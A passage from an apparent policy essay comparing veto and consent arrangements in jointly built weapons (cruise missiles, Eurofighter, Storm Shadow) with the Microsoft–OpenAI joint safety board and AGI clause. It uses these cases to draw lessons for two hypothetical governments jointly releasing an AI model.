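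### The second key Britain did not buy

Britain's lack of a key became a political issue in 1983, when 160 American cruise missiles were due to start arriving. These were low-flying nuclear missiles that the United States would own and operate from British bases. The British government relied on the 1952 joint decision formula.

William Rodgers, a former defence minister, told the Commons on 7 February that he supported NATO's policy on the missiles but wanted the Prime Minister and the President each to send a separate order, with British and American personnel carrying them out. He said the Thor agreement had covered the decision to launch, whereas the formula mentioned only the use of bases. David Penhaligon, a Liberal MP, feared that a "maverick President" could fire the missiles whatever the British government did, and wanted the Prime Minister to have "a physical 'No'".

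Peter Blaker, the minister replying, insisted that the formula required a joint decision and was "not just a matter of consultation". He said that every new government had examined the arrangement and found it satisfactory. He refused to explain how it worked or say whether the use of bases included launching and arming a missile. He also argued that two-key systems had existed only where the host government owned the missile or other means of delivery. The Americans had offered such a system for cruise missiles, but Britain would have had to buy and man the missiles, which would have required "hundreds of millions of pounds" and well over 1,000 extra servicemen, according to Hansard (1983).

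Nine days later Lord Belstead gave the House of Lords a higher figure, saying that providing 160 missiles would cost about £1,000 million, with running costs of tens of millions a year (Hansard, 1983).

Both figures were the cost of buying missiles, not of adding a British lock to American ones. Rodgers thought the Americans would agree to a cheaper arrangement if Britain asked, perhaps with joint crews and a British communications channel. Blaker admitted the government had not discussed this with the Americans, because it was satisfied with the existing rule. Cost was therefore a good reason not to repeat the Thor arrangement, but it did little to justify rejecting every kind of second key.

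The government could have made a better case by looking at how Thor had worked. Rodgers wrongly told the House that Americans had manned the missiles. The British veto had been strong mainly because the crews were British. A lone British officer at an American cruise missile site, like the lone American at a Thor site, would have relied on a key that the people around him might be able to bypass, though he would still have been harder to ignore than a formula.

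According to Hansard (1983), Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, told the Commons in November that the Americans had given a "categoric undertaking" not even to move the missiles out of their bases without a joint decision. If he was right, the promise covered more than the Thor key, which had controlled only the launch, but Britain had no physical means of enforcing it. Duke reports an opinion poll from the end of October, shortly after the United States had invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, in which 73% thought the Americans would fire the missiles even if the British government objected and 20% thought they would not.

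### Replacing the missing part

A physical veto requires a part that the other partner cannot replace in time. The Americans could not have replaced an RAF crew during a 15-minute countdown. The American veto was even stronger while the warheads were in storage, because Britain would probably have needed years to develop its own warhead for Thor. Once the warheads were on the missiles, a British crew could have bypassed the American veto by replacing a key.

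How long the withheld part must prevent use depends on the decision. A simple British lock on a cruise missile might have stopped a president who wanted to fire within the hour, the case that worried Penhaligon. It would have been much less useful against a government that had spent weeks planning an attack, because the Americans had built the missile and could presumably have removed the lock. They could also have used another weapon. Arden could usually delay releasing an AI model for a month, so whatever Brill withheld would have to be much harder to replace than a key.

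## Export and use vetoes over jointly built European weapons

A Eurofighter assembled in England has a centre fuselage from Germany, a left wing from Italy and a right wing from Spain. Germany can stop a British sale of the aircraft by blocking the export of the fuselages, and Britain would need years to set up its own production line. This veto is much stronger than the one that came with holding a key to a Thor missile. Because such vetoes are so strong, France and Germany have used their agreements mainly to limit them, whereas the Quebec clause created a veto.

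### Debré–Schmidt: a promise not to block

In December 1971 and February 1972 the German and French defence ministers, Helmut Schmidt and Michel Debré, signed an agreement on exporting the weapons their countries built together. Neither government would prevent the other from selling them to third countries, and each would promptly license the components the other needed. A government could refuse a licence only in exceptional cases, according to the passages reproduced in *Question écrite n° 64414*, a 2014 parliamentary question in the French Assemblée nationale.

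Germany could still refuse where its own law required, but the two governments would consult first. The agreement named the Transall transport aircraft, the Alpha Jet trainer, the RATAC radar and the Hot, Milan and Roland missiles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018), the German parliament's research service. The agreement would also cover later joint projects unless the governments made special arrangements.

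The Debré–Schmidt agreement put the burden of justification on the partner that wanted to object, unlike an ordinary consent clause. If Arden and Brill adopted the same rule, Arden could release the model on 1 June unless Brill gave an exceptional reason to object.

A French parliamentary report of April 2000, which the 2014 question cites, describes a further limit on the veto. A government that refused to supply components had to let its partner make them instead. The veto could therefore only delay a sale, though perhaps for a long time, since the partner would need the tools and a factory. According to the report, neither partner had vetoed a sale that the other had authorised.

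The German record mostly supports this. Exports of jointly produced weapons rose sharply after 1972. In 1977 Germany considered blocking a French sale of Hot and Milan anti-tank missiles to China and told France so, but the deal fell through for other reasons. In 1999 it opposed the export of a Tiger demonstration helicopter to Turkey. The research service mentions no other cases before 2000.

This harmony weakened Germany's own export policy. Its 1971 principles allowed very few direct arms sales outside its alliances and none to areas of tension, but French factories could sell German components to the customers these rules excluded. The research service thinks this practice spread to Germany's direct exports. During the 1970s Germany went from an insignificant arms exporter to one of the five largest, and in 1982 it replaced the principles with looser ones. A partner that waives its veto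 over a joint product may find it hard to defend stricter rules for its own products.

Germany later tightened its export policy, but nobody amended the agreement. In 2000 the German government reserved the right to oppose a partner's exports through consultation whenever its export principles required it. The research service considers this incompatible with the 1972 text. French deputies complained the same year that the agreement had no legal force in France, because neither government had published it, and that its exception left France with no guarantee of German parts. The text was still classified in Germany in 2018, although arms companies had long known its contents from defence ministry letters.

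### Small parts and a large veto

The trouble began with products that were not really joint. *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021) recounts that in 2012 and 2014 Germany stopped French companies from exporting armoured vehicles to two countries, one of them Saudi Arabia, by keeping German subcontractors from supplying parts. France thought this broke the spirit of the Debré–Schmidt agreement. But in its answer to the 2014 question, the French defence ministry admitted that the agreement was ambiguous about equipment that a company in one country had developed with its own money, using parts from the other.

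The deputy, Marion Maréchal-Le Pen, asked whether France should go back to purely national production. The ministry replied that this would cost more and leave France behind technologically. France found the veto annoying but still preferred it to paying for everything alone.

After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia, but France and Britain did not. Géhin and Quéau say the German ban did not apply to deliveries under existing licences, while members of the Bundestag wrote in a parliamentary question that it did. The Bundestag members' account fits better with the government's later statements, which refer to orders suspending licences.

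The ban applied to weapons that other countries had already promised to deliver. In February 2019 the French press reported that Germany was blocking the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, for Saudi Eurofighters. Jeremy Hunt, the British Foreign Secretary, wrote to his German counterpart that he was very concerned about the effect on British and European industry. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, said that joint weapons programmes with Germany made no sense if they were subject to export bans. Nicolas Industrie, a small French maker of heavy towing vehicles, reportedly lost half its jobs when Germany stopped a Saudi order that the firm was supplying through the German company Rheinmetall.

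Germany's partners could avoid its vetoes by no longer buying German parts. A 2019 working paper from BAKS, the German government's security policy academy, warned that companies were coming to prefer "German Free" weapons. If Brill refuses often enough, Arden may likewise build the next model without it, and Brill will have no say over how that model is used.

In March 2019, Germany again allowed its companies to supply parts for joint projects so that production could continue, according to the MPs' questions in the Bundesregierung's *Europäische Rüstungskooperation und das deutsch-französische Rüstungsabkommen*, a set of government answers from April 2020. Germany would also press its partners not to deliver finished weapons to Saudi Arabia and to keep the joint products out of the war in Yemen. When the MPs asked a year later whether any had been used there, the government said it had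 no information of its own.

### The 20% rule

France and Germany were by then negotiating a replacement for Debré–Schmidt. They planned to build a fighter and a tank together, and neither home market was large enough to pay for them. Tran (2019), in *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies*, reported that Éric Trappier, chair of the French aerospace industry association, was calling for a revision. A German spokesman confirmed in Augen geradeaus' *Deutsch-französische Rüstungvorhaben* (2019) that the governments had exchanged a paper of agreed principles in mid-January. The formal agreement took effect on 23 October 2019.

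The January paper, taz's *France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, sorts weapons into three groups. For government programmes such as the fighter and the tank, a partner may oppose an export only exceptionally, when the sale would compromise its "direct interests or national security". The same test applies to products of industrial cooperation between French and German companies. The paper gives a government at most two months to object. High-level consultations follow immediately, and for a government programme the objector must do everything possible to propose alternatives.

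The third group, which had caused the trouble since 2012, is everything else that contains a partner's parts. If those parts make up less than 20% of the finished system's value, the supplying country must issue the licence without delay, though it can still refuse in order to protect its direct interests or national security. At or above 20%, it keeps its ordinary right to decide whether to issue the licence.

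Suppose a French company sells an armoured vehicle for €5 million with €800,000 of German parts. The German share is 16%, so Germany waives its say over the export. If the German parts were instead an engine and gearbox worth €1.2 million, the share would be 24% and Germany could apply its own export rules. Spare parts, training and repairs do not count towards the total. The French company calculates the percentage, and German officials can ask French officials to confirm it.

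An annex excludes small arms, ammunition, bombs, missiles, tank turrets, tank chassis, aircraft engines and airframes from the waiver. The waiver would therefore not have applied to the Meteor missile, the case that had caused so much anger earlier that year. It is most useful for electronics, gearboxes and other parts that few people would think of as weapons.

The governments also did not define "direct interests". In 2020 the MPs asked whether a well-founded suspicion that the buyer would use the weapons for internal repression was enough to object. The German government answered that each case would have to be judged on its own, so the country that wants to object also largely decides whether it may. Géhin and Quéau call the result an agreement to disagree, because it separates the two export policies without bringing them closer. This is fair, but a duty to suggest alternatives is still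 worth having, and so is a deadline, since Churchill left a request for consent unanswered for weeks in 1945.

Spain joined France and Germany in a three-country version of the agreement on 17 September 2021, according to the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), which put the text before Parliament when Britain had not yet acceded. Any country can leave at six months' notice. Under the English text, a country that leaves must still honour the agreement for exports whose licences were requested before it left.

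A threshold like this would be hard to apply to an AI model. Arden and Brill could put a price on chips and electricity, but the value of a dataset or a training method is much more subjective. A contribution worth 5% of the budget might also be the one that makes the model dangerous. The annex handles this problem for weapons by listing the sensitive parts, and Brill could ask for a similar list of capabilities that always need its consent.

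### Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, the four partners in the Eurofighter (called the Typhoon in Britain), set their export rules in a 1986 memorandum. As the German MPs describe it, a partner may block a sale if it has good reason to suspect that the buyer will use the aircraft for internal repression or other persistent and systematic human rights abuses. The country that wins an export order leads the sale and assembles the aircraft, but it needs licensed parts from the other three.

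Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons from Britain in 2007 and had received them all before the dispute began. In March 2018 it signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more. Germany imposed its ban seven months later, and BAE Systems, the British manufacturer, could not build the new aircraft without German fuselages. In 2022 Germany allowed some equipment for the existing fleet through under the joint programme. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz said a decision on new jets was not on the agenda any time soon.

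On 7 January 2024 Annalena Baerbock, the German foreign minister, said in Jerusalem that Germany would no longer block the sale of Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Saudi Arabia had been fighting, had begun firing missiles at Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Saudi air defences had shot down some of the missiles. Baerbock argued that Saudi Arabia was contributing to Israel's security. A government spokesman said the next day that Chancellor Olaf Scholz agreed.

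This was a reversal for Baerbock, whose Green party had been among the strongest opponents of the sale. Her reason had little to do with repression inside Saudi Arabia, the ground given in the 1986 memorandum. Germany ended the block because its view of Saudi Arabia had changed, after more than five years in which British pressure had not been enough. The delay may also have lost Britain the order. Saudi Arabia had still not signed a contract for the 48 aircraft by the end of 2025, when Donald Trump said he would sell it American F-35s.

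### Eurofighters for Turkey

In November 2023 the Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said Turkey wanted to buy 40 Eurofighters. Britain and Spain supported the sale, but Germany opposed it. German politicians objected to Turkey's human rights record, its operations against Kurdish forces in Syria and its quarrels with Greece, another NATO member. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's support for Hamas that autumn added to their objections.

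Scholz softened during a visit to Istanbul in October 2024, when he said Turkey was a NATO member and that talks on the aircraft had begun. In March 2025 the Turkish authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, and the German press reported that the outgoing government was holding up the sale. Friedrich Merz's government, which took office in May, cleared the sale in July. Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement on 23 July, and on 27 October Keir Starmer and Erdoğan signed a deal in Ankara for 20 new Typhoons, worth up to £8 billion.

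Turkey's domestic politics had, if anything, got worse since 2023, but Germany now saw Turkey as more useful, with Russia still fighting in Ukraine and doubts growing about American protection. Merz visited Ankara three days after the signing and said the aircraft would serve NATO's common security. The sale also mattered to Britain because its Typhoon assembly line in Lancashire was running out of work and it had not won an export order for the aircraft since 2017. The first new aircraft are due in 2030, and Turkey also arranged to buy 24 used ones from Qatar and Oman to avoid the wait.

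In both cases Germany could delay a sale for years but had no say over how customers used the Eurofighters they already owned. Saudi Arabia, for example, had flown its first 72 over Yemen. A country that stops making spare parts can eventually ground a fleet, but this is a slow and expensive way to oppose a particular mission.

### Storm Shadow: who may say where a missile lands?

Britain and France jointly developed Storm Shadow, a cruise missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres, which the French call SCALP. Britain announced in May 2023 that it was giving some to Ukraine, and France followed in July. Both countries attached conditions, and Ukraine at first used the missiles only against Russian forces within Ukraine's internationally recognised territory.

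During 2024 Ukraine asked to fire the missiles at airfields and depots inside Russia. David Cameron, the British Foreign Secretary, said in Kyiv in early May that Ukraine had the right to strike there with British weapons. On 28 May President Emmanuel Macron said that Ukraine should be able to hit the bases from which Russia was attacking it, but not other targets in Russia. Yet no Storm Shadow landed in Russia that summer. Starmer discussed the question with President Joe Biden in Washington on 13 September but announced no decision.

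As donors, Britain and France each had a clear claim to set conditions on their own missiles. The American claim is less clear, since the United States had neither built the missiles nor donated them. The first possible basis for it was the American parts in the missiles. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a country that buys American military components needs American permission to pass them on. The United States had used this power over the same missile in 2018, when it held up a French sale of SCALPs to Egypt because they contained an American component. French ministers promised to find a substitute. A government instruction of February 2019 set out how France should pursue "ITAR free" weapons, according to SLDinfo's *An Update on French Arms Exports* (2023).

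The second ground for an American veto was data. Press reports in 2024 said that Storm Shadow depended on American information to find its way past Russian jamming and air defences. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had been reviewing Ukraine's long-range strikes for months, and that the review covered Storm Shadow because the missile relied on American targeting data. No government confirmed this in detail. But dependence on American data explains the 2024 dispute better than ITAR does, because the missiles had already been in Ukraine for a year and the dispute was about which targets Ukraine could hit with them.

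Britain also had a political reason to wait. Vladimir Putin had warned that such strikes would put NATO countries at war with Russia, and Starmer would not have wanted to face that threat without Biden's support. It is therefore hard to tell how much of America's influence over the decision came from a technical veto and how much from British caution.

In mid-November Biden let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia, after North Korean troops arrived to fight for Russia. Ukraine used them on 19 November and fired Storm Shadows into Russia's Kursk region the next day. The British government would not discuss the details. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said a few days later that Ukraine could fire French missiles into Russia in self-defence.

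The argument resumed in October 2025, when Ukraine hit a chemical plant in Russia's Bryansk region with Storm Shadow missiles. The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had just lifted a restriction on such strikes. Trump called the story false and said the United States had nothing to do with the missiles.

A supplier of mission data has a stronger hold over use than a supplier of parts. Germany can't withhold its fuselages once a customer has the aircraft, but a missile needs new data for each mission. If Brill contributed a training dataset to the joint model, it would likewise have nothing left to withhold after delivery. If it instead supplied a live feed of information about new security flaws, its hold would be more like the American one over the missile.

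### The fighter that Germany is not in

Britain, Italy and Japan are building a new fighter under the Global Combat Air Programme. They signed a treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023 that set up a joint organisation to run it. Germany was still blocking the sale of Typhoons to Saudi Arabia at the time and dropped its opposition 24 days later. Under the treaty, exports are one of the programme's aims and the partners should support each other's sales, but each government keeps its own licensing laws.

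Britain had an obvious reason to want this after its experience with Germany. Cost was another reason, since three air forces will buy only a few hundred aircraft between them and each additional customer spreads the development bill further.

The difficult partner this time was Japan, which had exported almost no weapons since the Second World War and whose rules barred it from selling a finished fighter. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told parliament in March 2024 that Japan would struggle to get the aircraft it wanted if it could not help bring down the price through exports. On 26 March his Cabinet changed the rules for this one aircraft. Japan may sell it only to countries with which it has a defence equipment transfer agreement (15 at the time), and not to a country where fighting is going on. The Cabinet must also approve each sale.

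Saudi Arabia was not among the 15. The restrictions apply to sales from Japan, so they do not by themselves stop Britain from selling the aircraft to Saudi Arabia. But a British-assembled fighter will contain Japanese parts, and a future Japanese government could face the same domestic pressure that Germany's did in 2018. The aircraft is due to enter service in 2035, and the partners' promise of support will not be tested until someone proposes a controversial buyer.

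## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint release board and a shared contract

Since 2019, OpenAI has trained frontier AI models using money and data centres supplied by Microsoft, which has held a licence to use the models. In 2021 the companies set up the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body meant to review frontier models before release. The next year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on Bing search users in India. By most accounts the board had not approved the test, and Microsoft suffered no known consequences.

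The contract also contained a clause that would have denied Microsoft access to any system advanced enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies rewrote the contract as OpenAI found other suppliers of compute, and by the spring of 2026 very little of the clause was left.

### What each company held

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the company's deal with OpenAI in a California court in May 2026. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, was suing OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its mission in order to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. Nadella said Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The investments totaled $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft also built supercomputers for OpenAI and sold it cloud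 computing through Azure.

In return Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how, a share of the profits, a return on its equity and payments for Azure. It also got an "exclusive" licence to use OpenAI's technology and build commercial products from it. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, so in practice the licence excluded everyone except the two partners. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and this was due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. It could also take part in "major decisions" that affected the sale of the technology.

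A few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, but most could not, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Lokmat Times carried through a news agency. In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the new head of Microsoft's AI work, was examining the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. Semafor reported that Microsoft's intellectual property rights allowed this, and that some people at OpenAI bristled at it because the two companies were also competitors.

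Microsoft was therefore the host partner. It owned the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had access to the weights. OpenAI had the researchers who could make the next model, which gave it strong bargaining power, but they needed Microsoft's machines to build it.

Accounts differ on how much control this gave Microsoft. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents on the $10 billion deal, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his team would "effectively" hand over control until OpenAI had repaid Microsoft's capital and more. A contributor to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum thread, thought Microsoft had no control and only received the technology. Nadella's testimony falls somewhere in between, since a right to take part in major decisions sounds closer to a consultation clause than to a veto.

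Microsoft did get one firm veto, if Dario Amodei's notes are right. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this promise his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to Tech Brew, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger that the promise led to. This is one participant's account, but it illustrates a risk of consent clauses, since a partner can use a veto for any reason and this one could protect Microsoft's investment from a safety measure.

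### What the joint board was meant to do

Microsoft (2023) gives the fullest public description of the Deployment Safety Board, in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Bing.

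Staff prepared detailed documents for the board, recording how each company had identified, measured and managed the risks. These covered adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review was also meant to discover what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

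Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside a finished product. This made sense, because a product can have safety measures that the bare model lacks, but it also meant that the joint review might cover something rather different from what users eventually used. One contributor to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an outsider, guessed that Microsoft had taken GPT-4 as it stood in August 2022 and adjusted it for Bing on its own, while OpenAI spent another six months training its own version with human feedback. The dates fit. If the guess is right, the joint board could have approved GPT-4 without knowing how Bing's version would behave.

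Microsoft's description of the board omits its members' names, how they voted, and the thresholds. It also does not explain what happened if the board withheld approval, so the board may have operated either a consent clause or only a consultation clause.

Both sides have since talked as if models needed approval before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Microsoft had gone ahead without it. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the company had obtained approval for the release that mattered. These remarks suggest that there was a consent clause, but neither shows that anyone could enforce it. The rules of the Combined Policy Committee had a similar gap.

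### The test in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. By November 2022 a user there was complaining about the behaviour of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, according to another Fortune article (2023). GPT-4 had finished training that August, so Microsoft could have been using it by then.

Kokotajlo made the accusation public in June 2024, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first.

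Frank Shaw, the Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and for a while it was his word against the company's, but later reporting has supported him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, also found that the test had bypassed the joint board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

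It is now fairly well established that the test used an early GPT-4. Madhyamam reports, without quoting the company's statement, that Microsoft has confirmed this, reversing Shaw's denial that any OpenAI model was involved. Microsoft's February 2023 comment is compatible with the confirmation, because a test that began with earlier models in 2020 could have moved to GPT-4 two years later.

Whether Microsoft needed approval is less certain. The published rule covered "downstream deployment" as well as a "first release". Giving a model to even a few real Bing users seems to be downstream deployment, though Microsoft might have argued that such a limited, early test was not a "first release". In the Times report, Shaw denied that the test had used the model at all, rather than claiming that such tests were exempt. That would be an odd defence if Microsoft thought it didn't need approval, but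 he may have been misinformed.

His remark about a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's October 2023 paper, according to which the joint board's processes date from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. Perhaps an earlier committee did the work and took the new name later. If so, the rules in force in late 2022 may have been looser than those Microsoft published a year later, and the approval requirement may have seemed less clear then than it does now.

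Accounts of who knew about the test are confusing. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Someone at OpenAI would have had to know about the test to advise against it, so most likely some staff knew of the plan while the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company did not. One of those directors, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. It is unclear how much Altman knew and when he learned it.

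### What happened to Microsoft afterwards

According to Kokotajlo, the joint board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Shaw's statement that a board approved the 2023 release does not contradict them, because a board could have overlooked a breach in November and still approved the same product in February.

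OpenAI also warned Microsoft to go slowly with the Bing launch, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Lokmat Times. Microsoft launched anyway in February 2023, to a limited group of users. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. In response, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in each session, among other measures. Ignoring the warning did fairly little lasting harm because the weights had stayed in the data centre.

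The timing helps explain why OpenAI did not object more strongly. Microsoft announced its new investment on 23 January 2023, about two months after the complaint from India. OpenAI was completing the largest deal in its history with the partner that had ignored the joint board, and it had no other cloud provider. Refusing to hand over its next model would probably have broken its contract, and it needed Microsoft's data centres to train that model. Britain had been in a similar position in 1945.

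In July 1945 the Americans at least wanted British consent on record before they dropped the bomb, whereas Microsoft seems to have gone ahead in India without asking the board. Outsiders found out only because the chatbot insulted people.

A smaller case from April 2024 had a different result. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia published a new AI model, then removed it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. An employee explained that Microsoft's rules required approval from "the company's Deployment Safety Board", according to a report reposted on Slashdot. The rule worked, but late, since anyone could have downloaded the weights before the model was removed. It was also much easier to enforce here because Microsoft was correcting its own researchers, who had no reason to resist, and little money depended on the model.

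### What OpenAI's directors were told

The joint board could restrain OpenAI only if OpenAI's managers told the truth about the board's decisions. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

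Several witnesses at the 2026 trial described a similar problem. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported that she also accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on managers keeping the directors informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

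Toner was also unimpressed by the science behind the reviews. In live coverage of the trial, Lopatto (2026) reported that she compared making AI models to alchemy and thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A board with a clear right to block a release may still be unable to judge which releases to block.

Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that directors should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The lawyers had asked him to assume that the events happened, so his testimony is not evidence that they did. Murati's testimony is better evidence because she was there. She had also supported Altman's return in 2023, which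 makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

Altman rejected the attacks on his character, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine's earlier investigation described memos in which senior OpenAI staff accused him of a long series of deceptions. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety thinking.

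According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the jury had to consider whether OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. The jurors did not have to decide what the joint board's rules meant, so the trial was unlikely to settle what happened in India.

Two governments would face the same difficulty. Arden's minister could tell Arden's parliament that Brill had agreed to three new features when Brill had agreed to only one. The simplest protection would be for the joint board to send its written decisions directly to the people who supervise each partner.

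### The AGI clause

The contract gave OpenAI a much stronger safeguard, at least on paper. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit directors would decide when the company had achieved it.

Suppose OpenAI had trained one model that fell just short of AGI and then another that qualified. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the first. Once the directors declared that the second was AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to use, sell or inspect it, even if it was running in Microsoft's own data centre.

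Unlike a consent clause, the AGI clause would have taken the most powerful product away from one partner altogether, and only OpenAI could declare that AGI had been reached. An owner of the data centres might accept such a term in 2019, when AGI seemed remote and OpenAI had very little to sell.

*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* opens by objecting that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without outperforming humans at most work, and that OpenAI apparently had to share everything below that threshold. It argues that Microsoft's decisions about deploying such systems would matter as much as OpenAI's. A commenter doubts that any system would ever reach the threshold, in which case Microsoft would keep its rights indefinitely.

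The definition could also easily have led to a lawsuit, because there is no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work" and OpenAI would have gained a great deal of money by declaring that it had met the definition. The companies seem to have recognised this. According to press reports in 2024 and 2025, their 2023 agreement added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which required a system to be capable of generating a set amount of profit, reportedly about $100 billion. Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it. This test was easier to measure but was even less related to how dangerous a system might be.

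### Five days in November 2023

The directors never declared AGI, but they used another of their formal powers when they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and the result suggests how a declaration might have gone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors, had prepared a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds of them said they would accept. Five days after the dismissal, the directors brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. When McCauley joined in 2018, she believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". She resigned after Altman returned.

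Microsoft had this influence without a seat on OpenAI's board. It had the data centres and a licence to the existing models, and if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had nearly everything it needed to carry on alone. The staff had their own reasons to want Altman back, so Microsoft's offer was only part of the pressure. But if OpenAI's directors could not dismiss their own chief executive, they would have found it very hard to cut off the company that supplied all their compute.

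### New suppliers and new terms

Microsoft's position as the only supplier began to weaken in January 2025. OpenAI wanted more data centres than Microsoft was ready to build, and it announced Stargate, a huge construction venture with Oracle, SoftBank and others. On the same day, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. OpenAI signed contracts that year with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google.

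In the same period, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which would make it easier to raise money. Microsoft still had a veto over this change, which OpenAI wanted badly, and used the veto to get better terms.

The companies announced the new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In the announcement, they did not name the experts, say who would choose them or give them a test to apply. Even so, a panel was better than leaving the decision to one interested party. Brill might want a similar body to decide whether a new version of the joint model has changed enough to need fresh consent.

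By then, however, the decision mattered much less, because the same agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. The announcement mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" for these models without defining them. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

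The companies counted models meant only for internal use as part of this research. OpenAI may eventually be able to deny Microsoft any access to its strongest models by never releasing them.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases. If so, Microsoft had something close to a real consent right over one stage of deployment, though the restriction was probably meant to protect its sales.

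Nadella confirmed at the trial that the 2025 restructuring had given Microsoft rights after AGI and removed the limit on its investment returns. He admitted that Microsoft now held a larger stake in the company than the nonprofit, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and that Schizer could not value OpenAI's intellectual property.

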